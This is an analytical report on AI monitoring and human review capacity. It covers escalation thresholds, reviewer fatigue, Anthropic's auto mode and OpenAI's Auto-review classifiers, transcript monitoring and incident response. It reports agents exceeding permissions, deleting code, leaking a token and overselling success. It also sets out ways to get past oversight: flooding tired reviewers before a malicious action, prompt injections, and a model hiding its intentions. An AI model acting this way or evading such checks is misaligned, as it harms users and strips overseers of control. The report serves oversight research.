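Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, tested a version of this rule on content moderation, where a language model decides whether a post or video violates a policy. The model can answer no, yes, not enough evidence, or unclear policy. A small second model then estimates how likely the answer is to be correct, using the probability the language model gave each answer, the confidence it reported, and whether it chose one of the two inconclusive answers. If the estimate is below a threshold, the case goes to a person.

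The "inconclusive" answers also help route the work. Cases with missing evidence can go to a senior reviewer. If a rule is unclear, someone needs to rewrite it, which should prevent similar cases from coming back. Asking the language model to reason step by step made it more confident without making its confidence more accurate.

The tests used 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The researchers compared their method with simpler ones that use a single signal, such as the gap in probability between the model's two most likely answers. The table compares it with the cheapest of these for each model. The numbers of errors caught are calculated from the paper's review counts and F1 scores (F1 combines detection rate and precision).

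| Model and material | Reviews, single signal | Errors caught | Reviews, new method | Errors caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini, text | 331 | 117 of 150 | 148 | 105 of 150 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, text | 248 | 120 of 150 | 162 | 108 of 150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, text | 315 | 117 of 150 | 227 | 111 of 150 |
| GPT-4o mini, video | 107 | 43 of 45 | 80 | 38 of 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, video | 90 | 30 of 45 | 20 | 8 of 45 |

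On text, people had 55% fewer cases to review with GPT-4o mini, but 12 more errors were missed. In the bottom row, reviews fell by 78%, but the number of errors caught fell by almost as much, so a review count means little without a detection rate. The method doesn't always reduce review. For Qwen3-14B on text, it raised the number of reviews from 84 to 205, and for two of the open models on video, it changed nothing.

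Bachar and colleagues also report that the expected cost for GPT-4o mini on text fell from $132 to $38. This overstates the saving because their formula adds the cost of every missed error and also subtracts the same amount for every caught one, so each catch counts twice. They set the cost of a review at about 0.64 times the cost of an error. If each error is counted once, the new method's 45 missed errors and 148 reviews cost as much as 140 errors, compared with 150 for using no reviewers and 245 for the single-signal method. By the break-even rule, a review at this cost ratio saves money only if the chance of an error is above 64%. In the new method's queue, 71% of the cases were errors, just enough to save money, compared with 35% in the single-signal queue.

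That 71% precision would not hold when monitoring for rare problems, because the researchers fixed the share of errors in the test sets at roughly one in six. If only 1 case in 1,000 were an error, a method with the same detection and false alarm rates would have a precision of about 1.2%.

### Queues and tired reviewers

The calculation of 21 reviewers for 841 hours leaves no slack. Twenty-one people working 40 hours supply 840 hours, so the backlog would grow by about an hour every week. Even a team with enough hours in total can have long waits, because cases don't arrive evenly. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, treats escalation as a queue, with cases arriving at random and varying in length. For a single reviewer who is busy a share ρ of the time, the standard result for the average wait is

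$$\text{wait} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,t$$

At five minutes a case, a reviewer with the 281 filtered cases is busy 59% of the time, and a case waits about seven minutes on average. The average wait rises to 45 minutes if the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, and to more than eight working hours at 99%. If cases arrive as fast as the reviewer can handle them, or faster, the queue keeps growing and the wait has no stable average.

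A long wait for review matters most for actions that soon become impossible to undo. *SARC* therefore requires software to block an action if no reviewer can reach it in time. This is safe, but it delays the people waiting for the agent to finish. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load per reviewer, above which the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

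The queue model assumes that a reviewer's hundredth decision is as good as the first. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) examines what happens if later decisions are worse. The study uses 125 actions by coding agents. Turan labelled them by hand, 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions that should never run. Many of the 125 are deliberately difficult, such as a disguised command to delete files, or a deletion that looks alarming but is routine. Fixed rules score the clear cases for risk, and a language model scores the rest. Actions that score above a threshold go to a reviewer.

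The scores were not good enough to decide much without people, because the monitor had to escalate almost every safe action to avoid letting through any dangerous one. It is also debatable which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label the set while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Agreement among all three was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

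The reviewer in the main experiment is a formula. After ℓ reviews, the probability that the reviewer recognises a dangerous action is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\,\ell - C)\bigr)$$

The reviewer is 100% reliable for the first *C* reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further review until reliability reaches a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of *C* = 25, reliability falls to 60% after 45 reviews and reaches the minimum after 65. Turan varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the monitor never escalated them or because the tired reviewer approved them.

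| Reviews before tiring | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if all escalated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating more actions can lower safety because each review uses attention that later cases need. Suppose a reviewer who has just passed capacity still has 20 actions to check, half of them dangerous. Adding one harmless action to the front of the queue lowers the chance of catching each dangerous one by two percentage points. On average, this lets through 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 more dangerous actions, with no benefit from the extra review. Escalating another action helps only if its chance of being dangerous, multiplied by the reviewer's reliability, exceeds this loss.

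An attacker can exploit the same effect by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with a capacity of 25, a monitor that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A monitor that escalated 26% of routine actions stopped every attack until there were about 100 harmless actions, but with around 250, the attack succeeded 80% of the time.

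The result follows from the assumed formula, as Turan says, and no real people reviewed any actions. Two thirds of the test actions are dangerous, far more than in ordinary traffic, so the safest escalation rates of 64% and 72% are useless as targets. The general effect may well be stronger in ordinary traffic, where most of the extra actions escalated would be harmless and reviewing them would bring little benefit. But that depends on how quickly people tire. The model also leaves out breaks and shift changes, the obvious remedies for fatigue.

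In earlier work, *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) assume a gentler performance curve, in which people improve as they settle into a task, then decline towards a lower level as the work accumulates. Their software learns to divide cases between a person and an AI classifier within a fixed budget, based partly on how many cases the person has already handled. In tests that again used simulated people, it was more accurate than methods that assume constant human performance.

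The system in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) learns from a person's recent results, without assuming in advance how their accuracy will decline. It escalates a case when the person is currently at least as likely as the model to be right. The researchers tested it on simulated people whose changes in accuracy were matched to those of real volunteers who had labelled images. For a simulated volunteer whose accuracy fell sharply partway through, the combined accuracy of person and model rose from 90.4% to 93.7%. The gain was similar when the researchers replayed the real volunteer's answers.

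A weakness of this approach for oversight is that the model takes over more decisions as the person tires, including ones it may get wrong. The system also learns about the person only from the cases it escalates, so if it escalates very few, it can't detect when the person has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally sending the person a case just to check.

A little evidence for selective escalation comes from outside these simulations of fatigue. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment on covert misbehaviour by agents. In a single comparison at one setting, targeted escalation improved the detection rate by about 15% over blanket oversight, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

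### Why the riskiest case may not come first

When there are more flags than reviewers can handle, reviewers may do more good by starting with cases where a review can still change the outcome than with those most likely to be real problems. Anthropic's internal log of incidents includes one agent that deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction and another that uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. Someone who spots an exposed token can cancel it at once, but confirming a deletion doesn't help recover the code if the deletion is final and there is no backup.

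Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, put this into a formula for checking AI answers before users see them:

$$\text{review value} = \frac{r\,c\,h}{q}$$

Here *r* is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, *c* is how readily a reviewer could correct it, *h* is the harm it would do and *q* is the cost of the review. Suppose a probable deletion has a risk of 0.95 and a correctability of 0.1, while a possible token leak has a risk of 0.5 and a correctability of 0.9. If harm and review cost are equal, the values are 0.095 and 0.45, so the token leak should come first even though it is less certain.

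The researchers tested the idea on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims. They had inserted errors into half of the answers, such as changed numbers, reversed directions and overstated conclusions. The budget allowed 144 reviews. The researchers ranked the answers by risk alone for one queue and by review value for the other, using the same risk scores for both. Almost all the answers in both queues were wrong, so each queue left about 60% of the 360 errors unreviewed, the lowest share possible with 144 reviews. The review-value queue contained about 102 errors that could be corrected with the available evidence, compared with about 43 in the risk queue.

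Despite this improvement, the share of errors left unreviewed, weighted by severity, rose from 55% to 67%. The researchers had scored wrong numbers as mild and easy to correct, and claims that overstated their scope as twice as harmful but very hard to correct. In a breakdown of one run, the review-value queue included nearly all the wrong numbers and none of the overstated claims. A safety team that used this ranking could spend its review time on minor errors.

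The ranking also depends heavily on the correctability scores, which Park and colleagues chose by hand. Raising both components of those scores by 0.2 erased the advantage. For monitoring, the formula needs a broader measure of what a review can achieve. Nobody can undo a permanent deletion, but investigating it may reveal a faulty instruction that would cause ten more deletions.

Companies can also save time within a case by asking the reviewer only the questions that need a person. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Should Humans Step In?*, using 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and the researchers tried to predict the average score given by human reviewers. They found that a human opinion on an aspect is most useful when it affects the final score and can't already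 be predicted from the AI's score. If the AI always scores an aspect too high by the same amount, no human needs to check that aspect, because subtracting that amount corrects the error. With human opinions on three well-chosen aspects, the predictions were almost as accurate as with all ten.

A monitoring pipeline could similarly ask a reviewer whether the user authorised a command, and use software to check whether the command ran. This would reduce *t*, the minutes per case, without discarding any flags. But the saving in the peer-review study is probably too high, because the researchers used a language model to extract the human opinions from finished reviews, so those opinions were already closely tied to the scores they were supposed to predict.

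## How much human review have monitors saved?

Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic give a rough idea of how many transcripts their staff read and how often their coding agents stop to ask for permission. The figures count cases, not hours, and converting them to hours requires guessing what people would have done without a monitor. That guess is fairly safe for permission requests, which many users were answering by hand, but much harder for transcripts, since nobody was ever going to read them all.

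### Reading transcripts

Each week, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts from inside the company, and people read about 50. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, use these figures to estimate the total number of transcripts, which Anthropic doesn't report. (They work at Apollo Research, and "handoff" is their term for AI companies delegating AI research to AI agents.) The estimate also needs the flag rate. They take this from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which puts it at one to two transcripts in every thousand. So:

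- at two per thousand, the total is 100,000 / 0.002, or 50 million transcripts a week;
- at one per thousand, it is 100,000 / 0.001, or 100 million.

People therefore read between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of the transcripts, or at most one in a million. The flag rate and the numbers of flags and human reviews come from Anthropic, and Apollo inferred the total number of transcripts and the percentages.

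According to Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time in August 2026. That is about 300 million agent-minutes a week, or three to six minutes for each of Apollo's transcripts. The median session in the *TraceLab* data lasts about five minutes, so by this rough check the estimate is at least plausible.

This estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so the company-wide total is higher. It also assumes that the flag rate applies to every transcript on that platform. If the rate applies only to the transcripts the monitors read, and they read a quarter of all transcripts, the true total is four times as large.

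For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues estimate from the company's own reporting that its monitoring escalates 0.001% to 0.01% of internal coding-agent transcripts for review.

If people took 10 to 40 minutes per transcript, as the annotators in *Inter-Agent Influence* did, Anthropic would need between about 200,000 and 1.7 million full-time readers to read every transcript. No company would hire that many, so it makes little sense to count their wages as savings from monitoring.

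OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, is an even more extreme case. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them all. A computer checked the finished proof, so nobody had to read the agents' other output to trust the result. But checking the proof doesn't show what the agents did along the way, such as whether they exceeded their permissions.

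Reading everything is more feasible when people read only the output of their own agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this would take even the company's non-technical employees half their working week. That is possible, but it would leave them only half the week for other work.

Compared with the other extreme, in which Anthropic reviews nothing, monitoring adds human work. Reading 50 transcripts a week at 10 to 40 minutes each takes 8 to 33 hours, not counting the time engineers spend building and maintaining the monitors. In return, the company has some chance of noticing problems it would otherwise miss. For internal transcripts, no review is probably the most realistic baseline, because the volume grew so quickly that people could never have read them all.

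A third possibility is to have people read transcripts at random. This comparison makes it possible to ask how much reading would find the same number of problems. Suppose people read *R* transcripts that a monitor has selected, and a share *s* of them contain a real problem. If the base rate is *b*, the number of random transcripts they would have to read to find as many problems is, on average,

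$$n = \frac{R\,s}{b}$$

With the base rate of 1 in 10,000 and the 29% precision from the earlier worked example, 50 selected transcripts contain 14 or 15 real problems. To find as many in a random sample, people would have to read 145,000 transcripts, which would take at least 24,000 hours. If only 2% of the selected transcripts contained a real problem, people would find one a week, and finding one in a random sample would mean reading 10,000 transcripts, which would take about 1,700 hours. The first estimate is more than 14 times the second, and both are far below the millions of hours needed to read everything.

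| What people would do without monitors | Reading time per week | Effect of monitoring |
|---|---:|---|
| Read every transcript | 8.3 to 67 million hours | Saves almost all of it |
| Read enough random transcripts to find 14 or 15 problems | 24,000 to 97,000 hours | Saves almost all of it |
| Read enough random transcripts to find one problem | 1,700 to 6,700 hours | Saves about 99% |
| Read nothing | None | Adds 8 to 33 hours |

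The middle rows are the most informative, but their base rates and precisions are invented, and nobody outside Anthropic can replace them with real figures. GovAI notes that the company reports how often its monitors flag artificial attacks, but not how many of those attacks get through the later filters to a person. Readers therefore can't tell from a count of 50 reviews whether the filters discarded half the real problems.

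Random reading, unlike selected reading, can also show how common a problem is. If people read *n* random transcripts and find nothing, they can be 95% confident that the base rate is below about 3/*n*. That limit is 6% after 50 transcripts. After a year at the same pace (2,600 transcripts), it is 0.12%, still more than ten times the base rate in the example. Random reading is therefore a poor way to look for rare disasters, but it works for common faults such as overselling success, which would turn up in about one of every 55 sessions at the rate found in SWE-chat.

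### Approving actions: OpenAI's Auto-review

The saving is clearer for permission requests, because people do review these when no monitor does. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replaced most of the requests in Codex. By default, Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands. The user has to approve anything beyond that, including ordinary network requests. Users who find this tiresome can switch to Full Access mode, which removes both the sandbox and the approval requests.

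Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, keeps the sandbox but sends the requests to a second AI agent. This agent approves or denies each one after considering what the user asked for, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. It can approve a risky action if the user explicitly requested it. The agent gives a reason for each denial, and in more than half of these cases Codex then finds an acceptable solution without asking the user. After repeated denials, the software stops the session.

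OpenAI illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from its own use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user in the default mode, but Auto-review approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to proceed after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so there were 3 interruptions instead of 720. If these sessions averaged 101 tool calls, as those in *TraceLab* did, interruptions would fall from about seven per session to one every 33 sessions.

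Fewer requests save users fairly little time on clicking. At ten seconds per request, which is a guess, 717 fewer requests save about two hours per 10,000 actions. The larger benefit is probably that the user can leave the agent running and do something else, but this is harder to measure because it depends on what the user does with the time.

To measure how often Auto-review denies requests it should approve, Trębacz and colleagues ran it on requests from March 2026 that OpenAI staff had approved. It approved 99.1% of them, so its false alarm rate on these requests is 0.9% if the staff were always right, and lower if they approved some dangerous actions. Auto-review denied only 0.07% of all actions, including those inside the sandbox, but most actions never reached it.

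Real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to measure misses, so OpenAI used largely artificial cases:

- Auto-review missed 9.7% of cases in which an overeager agent would have transferred data by mistake, weakened security or done something irreversible.
- It missed 0.7% of prompt injections designed to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. With destructive deletions and data tampering included, it missed 9.8%, although the researchers considered most of those extra cases too minor to block.
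- On the hard version of MonitoringBench, a test that uses whole transcripts, it missed 3.9%. A transcript counts as caught if Auto-review would reject any action in it, which is an easier standard than rejecting the right one.

OpenAI warns users not to treat Auto-review as a guarantee of security. Human and automated testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It also doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make its request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

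### Approving actions: Anthropic's auto mode

Claude Code has a similar feature, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without any check. Almost everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A quick first stage outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it blocks the action, a second stage processes the same material and reasons before deciding.

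The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of tool calls, where a malicious web page might have planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Removing the user's messages made it miss fewer overeager actions, but it then blocked things users had plainly asked for.

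The company tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms, real tool calls | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, artificial data leaks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage is a deliberate trade of safety for fewer interruptions. It cuts false alarms by about 95%, from 850 to 40 per 10,000 tool calls, but more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through.

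The 17% miss rate is uncertain, because 9 misses in 52 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. It may also be too low, because Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee had denied the action or something had flagged it later, so the set can't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might write "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent would overwrite the project's history. The request permits some cleanup, but not overwriting the history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to fix this, but every change did more harm than good.

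Anthropic doesn't report what share of actions still go to people. A denial normally goes back to the agent, which tries something safer. After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, the software hands control to the user. If false alarms are independent, they should rarely cause this on their own, since at a rate of 0.4% it takes 5,000 checked calls on average to accumulate 20. But they may well not be independent, because an agent that retries a wrongly blocked command in slightly different words is likely to be blocked again.

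### Did the people who approved actions catch much?

Skipping a human approval reduces safety little if the person would have approved a dangerous action anyway. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled experiment that tested how often people do this. A research company hired 1,053 testers, who understood that they were taking part in a coding study. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They also gave the same commands to auto mode.

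| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. The gap is too large to be due to chance. But the testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and an engineer protecting a live database would presumably check more carefully. The commands were also obviously dangerous, which suits a classifier whose main weakness is judging consent. Anthropic says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that people check important production changes themselves.

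Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. A model graded each one for the harm done and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because both groups exclude sessions that the pipeline didn't flag.

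Outside tests produced a wide range of results. Apollo Research, working with Anthropic, inserted artificial attacks into real coding transcripts. Auto mode missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Anthropic cautions that the 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use, because the attacks were far more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

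*Measuring the Permission Gate*, a separate test of auto mode, found a much higher miss rate. Its tasks made the user's aim clear, but not how much the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the researchers created 128 scenarios and had Claude Opus judge the 253 resulting actions, with people verifying its judgements. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions, or 19.8%.

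Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from what counts as a miss. For actions that went to the classifier, the miss rate was 70.3%. These rates imply that the classifier examined 91 of the 142 excessive actions and missed 64. The other 51 never reached it, because auto mode automatically allows file edits inside the project. Anthropic exempts these edits because people can review them later through version control, the system that records every change to the code, so auto mode mostly postpones human review of them rather than eliminating it.

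The remaining gap comes from the test scenarios. They were deliberately ambiguous, and the classifier is bad at judging consent, so neither 81% nor 7% is an estimate for ordinary traffic. Both figures help show which requests are safe to hand over.

| | OpenAI's Auto-review | Anthropic's auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Test for false alarms | Requests that staff had approved | 10,000 tool calls by staff |
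| False alarm rate | Up to 0.9% of requests | 0.4% of tool calls |
| Misses, overeager agent | 9.7% (artificial cases) | 17% (52 real cases) |
| Misses, attacks or data leaks | 0.7% to 9.8% | 5.7% |
| Misses, other tests | 3.9% | 7% to 81% |
| Actions still sent to the user | About 3 in 10,000 | No figure, only the fallback rule |

The tests behind these columns used different material, so the columns don't show which product is better. In the one direct comparison, which Anthropic commissioned, the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without automated approval, the success rates were 0.09% on average for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the difference comes from the models. Auto-review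 stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while auto mode had almost none to stop. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

### Which approvals would people really have made?

OpenAI's figure of 720 requests applies to a user who would have answered all of them. For someone who worked in Full Access mode, Auto-review saves no approvals. It adds three interruptions per 10,000 actions but provides a check where there was none. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's users allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers nearly anything an agent could do.

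Claude Code users had taken similar shortcuts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and as of June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically allowed certain shell commands. Most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any code. Auto mode sets such rules aside, so these users now have more of their agents' actions checked.

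Suppose 1,000 sessions would each produce seven requests in the default mode, but a quarter of the sessions run without checks. The saving appears to be 7,000 requests, but people would have answered only 5,250. The broad rules reduce this further, by an amount that depends on which commands the agents run. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, so they would have carefully considered even fewer of those that remain.

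Skipping approvals during a session can also create more review work later. Anthropic reports that, among its team and business customers, auto mode users submit about 25% more pull requests. Users weren't randomly assigned to auto mode, so the difference may arise because keen users adopted it first. But if auto mode does cause the increase, a team that spends 100 hours a week on code review would need another 25 to review every pull request as carefully as before. That could easily exceed the time saved on approvals.

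### The work that monitoring creates

False alarms are the most obvious new work that monitors create. If people had to review all of Anthropic's 100,000 weekly flags at five minutes each, it would take about 8,300 hours a week, or more than 200 full-time reviewers. Later automated filters spare the company that work, but it would be misleading to count those hours as a saving, because without the monitor there would be no flags to review.

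Someone also has to write the criteria and keep them up to date. Auto mode comes with more than 20 rules for what to block, and customers can add their own exceptions and lists of trusted websites, storage and code repositories. By default, auto mode trusts only the repository the user is working in, so a company that doesn't list its internal services as trusted can expect false alarms whenever an agent uses one. OpenAI tracks how often Auto-review approves, denies and delays actions, how often users overrule it, and which commands it flags most. It also pays for regular attacks by human and automated testers.

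Whether building a monitor saves time overall depends on how many actions a company's agents take. At OpenAI's rates, a company whose agents take 100,000 actions a week would get 7,200 requests, which would take 20 hours to answer at ten seconds each. An Auto-review system would eliminate nearly all of that work. If two engineers needed 12 weeks to build it (960 hours) and maintenance took five hours a week, the company would recover the time after 960 / (20 − 5), or 64 weeks. With ten times as many actions, it would take about five weeks. A smaller company would do better to use a ready-made monitor and spend its effort on the settings.

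The most detailed evidence on how agents change people's work comes from a study of Anthropic's own staff by Wilmers and colleagues, who used employment records, logs of AI use, surveys, calendars and 17 long interviews, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news article from 华尔街见闻. By August 2026, the agents that employees personally directed worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Human attention became the limit on what the agents could produce. Employees responded by building tools to see what agents were doing and by monitoring their progress, described in the study as "meta-work".

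Meta-work rose from 10% to 22%, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). Accounts differ on what these percentages measure. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, describes the 22% as a share of employees' time, more than double the share a year earlier. But it also reports that the figure comes from an analysis of chat summaries. These would show what people used Claude for, not how long they worked, so the 22% is more safely read as a share of sessions with Claude.

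The share of sessions devoted to meta-work rose substantially, and the number of those sessions rose even faster because the total was growing. If the total doubled over the same period, the number of meta-work sessions would have increased 4.4 times. Safety monitoring did not necessarily cause this growth. Much of meta-work is ordinary management, such as checking whether an agent has finished or is stuck, and people with more agents have more of it to do whether or not a monitor is running.

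The study also found that agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for human input, and that engineers each submitted 5.1 times as many code changes as in December 2025. If people still reviewed the same share of those changes with the same care, code review would have grown about fivefold. More likely, they review a smaller share, review faster or leave more of the reviewing to Claude. Wilmers and colleagues found no difference between agents and people in how often their code was later deleted or reversed, which suggests that the agents' code did not create extra repair work. They compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and acknowledge that the timing of adoption was not random.

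Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. The increase could have many causes in a company that tripled in size over the same year, so it's weak evidence about agents.

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, interprets the study through cognitive systems engineering, a field that has examined how people work with automation since the early 1980s. The field's central idea is that automation changes people's work rather than just reducing it. Hochstein also points out that Wilmers and colleagues do not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. This is a good objection to treating the 80% waiting time as waste, because an idle agent costs little compared with a person, and hurrying the person to keep the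 agent busy would make review less careful.

Bot Mutiny reports that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing because Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market. The company benefits if people believe its product multiplies output. The study's finding that managing the product takes up a growing part of Anthropic employees' work is easier to believe, because it helps the company less.

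### Evidence from outside AI companies

Anthropic's customers report savings, but these are success stories published by the company selling the product, with no control group and no count of hours. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto says permissions take noticeably less effort than before. The engineer has started 2,425 Claude Code sessions since December and now runs jobs unattended that used to stall waiting for approval.

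About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a denial, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per checked tool call, a session with 26 checked calls has a 10% chance (1 − 0.996²⁶) of at least one false alarm. Without knowing how many of the denials were correct, nobody can tell whether auto mode prevented accidents at Gusto or only redirected the agent needlessly.

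According to other customers' stories, Adobe uses auto mode for agents that build and check web pages, and Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses it for research agents that work overnight. At both companies, the automated check replaces supervision during the work, but engineers still receive the finished pull requests for review.

Content moderation at least has a controlled comparison, in which Bachar and colleagues tested a model that picks which decisions people should check. With GPT-4o mini on text, their method needed 148 reviews, 84% fewer than the roughly 900 needed to check every decision, but it missed 45 errors. The test used stored examples, and nobody timed working moderators. The remaining cases may take longer than average to review because they were difficult for the model.

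A monitor can reduce the number of reviews by more than it reduces the hours of work. In a hypothetical hospital, staff check 1,000 AI-written patient letters a week at three minutes each, which takes 50 hours. A monitor then clears 900 of the letters and passes on the 100 most doubtful, which take six minutes each. Staff now spend 10 hours a week reading letters and 8 hours maintaining the monitor. The number of reviews has fallen by 90%, but total hours have fallen by only 64%, from 50 to 18.

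A hospital or customer service centre that already pays people to check AI output could directly measure how much review time a monitor saves. It could randomly assign cases to full human review or to review with a monitor, and record all the hours in both groups, including those spent on maintenance and false alarms. A monitor can always save time by passing fewer cases to people, so the saving is real only if people and the monitor together catch about as many errors as people alone. To check this, the organisation would also need to put known errors into both groups.

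## How much incident response work can be automated?

Software can detect an incident, sort the alerts and stop an AI agent within minutes, but people still do most of the work that follows. They establish what happened, decide how much to shut down, repair the damage and tell those affected. The time this takes varies widely. OpenAI stopped one misbehaving agent in under three hours, while Anthropic took months to notice that its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

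Incident response has six stages, though in practice they overlap.

| Stage | What software does now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Flags suspicious activity, often within minutes | Follow up tips and notice what no monitor reads |
| Triage | Filters, ranks and groups flags | Decide which flags are real and which are urgent |
| Investigation | Searches logs and checks possible causes | Choose the questions and weigh the evidence |
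| Containment | Blocks actions and ends sessions | Shut down larger systems and check that the agent has stopped |
| Repair | Proposes changes to code | Undo damage, approve fixes and change how models are trained |
| Reporting | Collects records and checks drafts | Decide what to disclose, and to whom |

### From action to shutdown

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed the timings of an incident involving one of its agents. Pistillo and colleagues use them to illustrate three delays that they think AI companies should report to governments:

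| Delay | Time in the OpenAI incident |
|---|---:|
| From the agent's action to the monitor's flag | Up to 15 minutes |
| From the flag to the start of human review | 3 minutes |
| From the start of review to the end of the run | 2.5 hours |

The delays total at most 2 hours and 48 minutes. The last one, from when a person started looking to when the run stopped, makes up 89% of that, so instant detection and triage would have saved only 18 minutes. An agent working at the pace of the median *TraceLab* session (25 tool calls in about five minutes) would make about 750 tool calls during that last delay.

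The timings don't show why the last step took so long. The reviewer may have needed time to understand a long transcript, in which case a better summary would help. Or the reviewer may have understood it immediately but had to find someone with the authority to stop the run, in which case a better summary wouldn't help. According to an OpenAI report cited by Pistillo and colleagues, reviewers should either quickly dismiss a flag as a false alarm or pause the agent within 30 minutes. If that target already applied, this response took five times as long as the target allowed.

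A company can pause an agent automatically as soon as the monitor flags it, and investigate afterwards. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on the monitor's precision. Suppose each false alarm wastes $200 of work. At the 29% precision of the filtered flags in the earlier worked example, automatic pausing is worthwhile if a real problem would otherwise cost more than about $490 (0.71 × 200 / 0.29) before a person stopped it. At the 0.9% precision of the unfiltered flags, the threshold is about $22,000. A company could therefore reasonably pause agents automatically for a few kinds of flag that indicate severe problems and leave the rest to reviewers.

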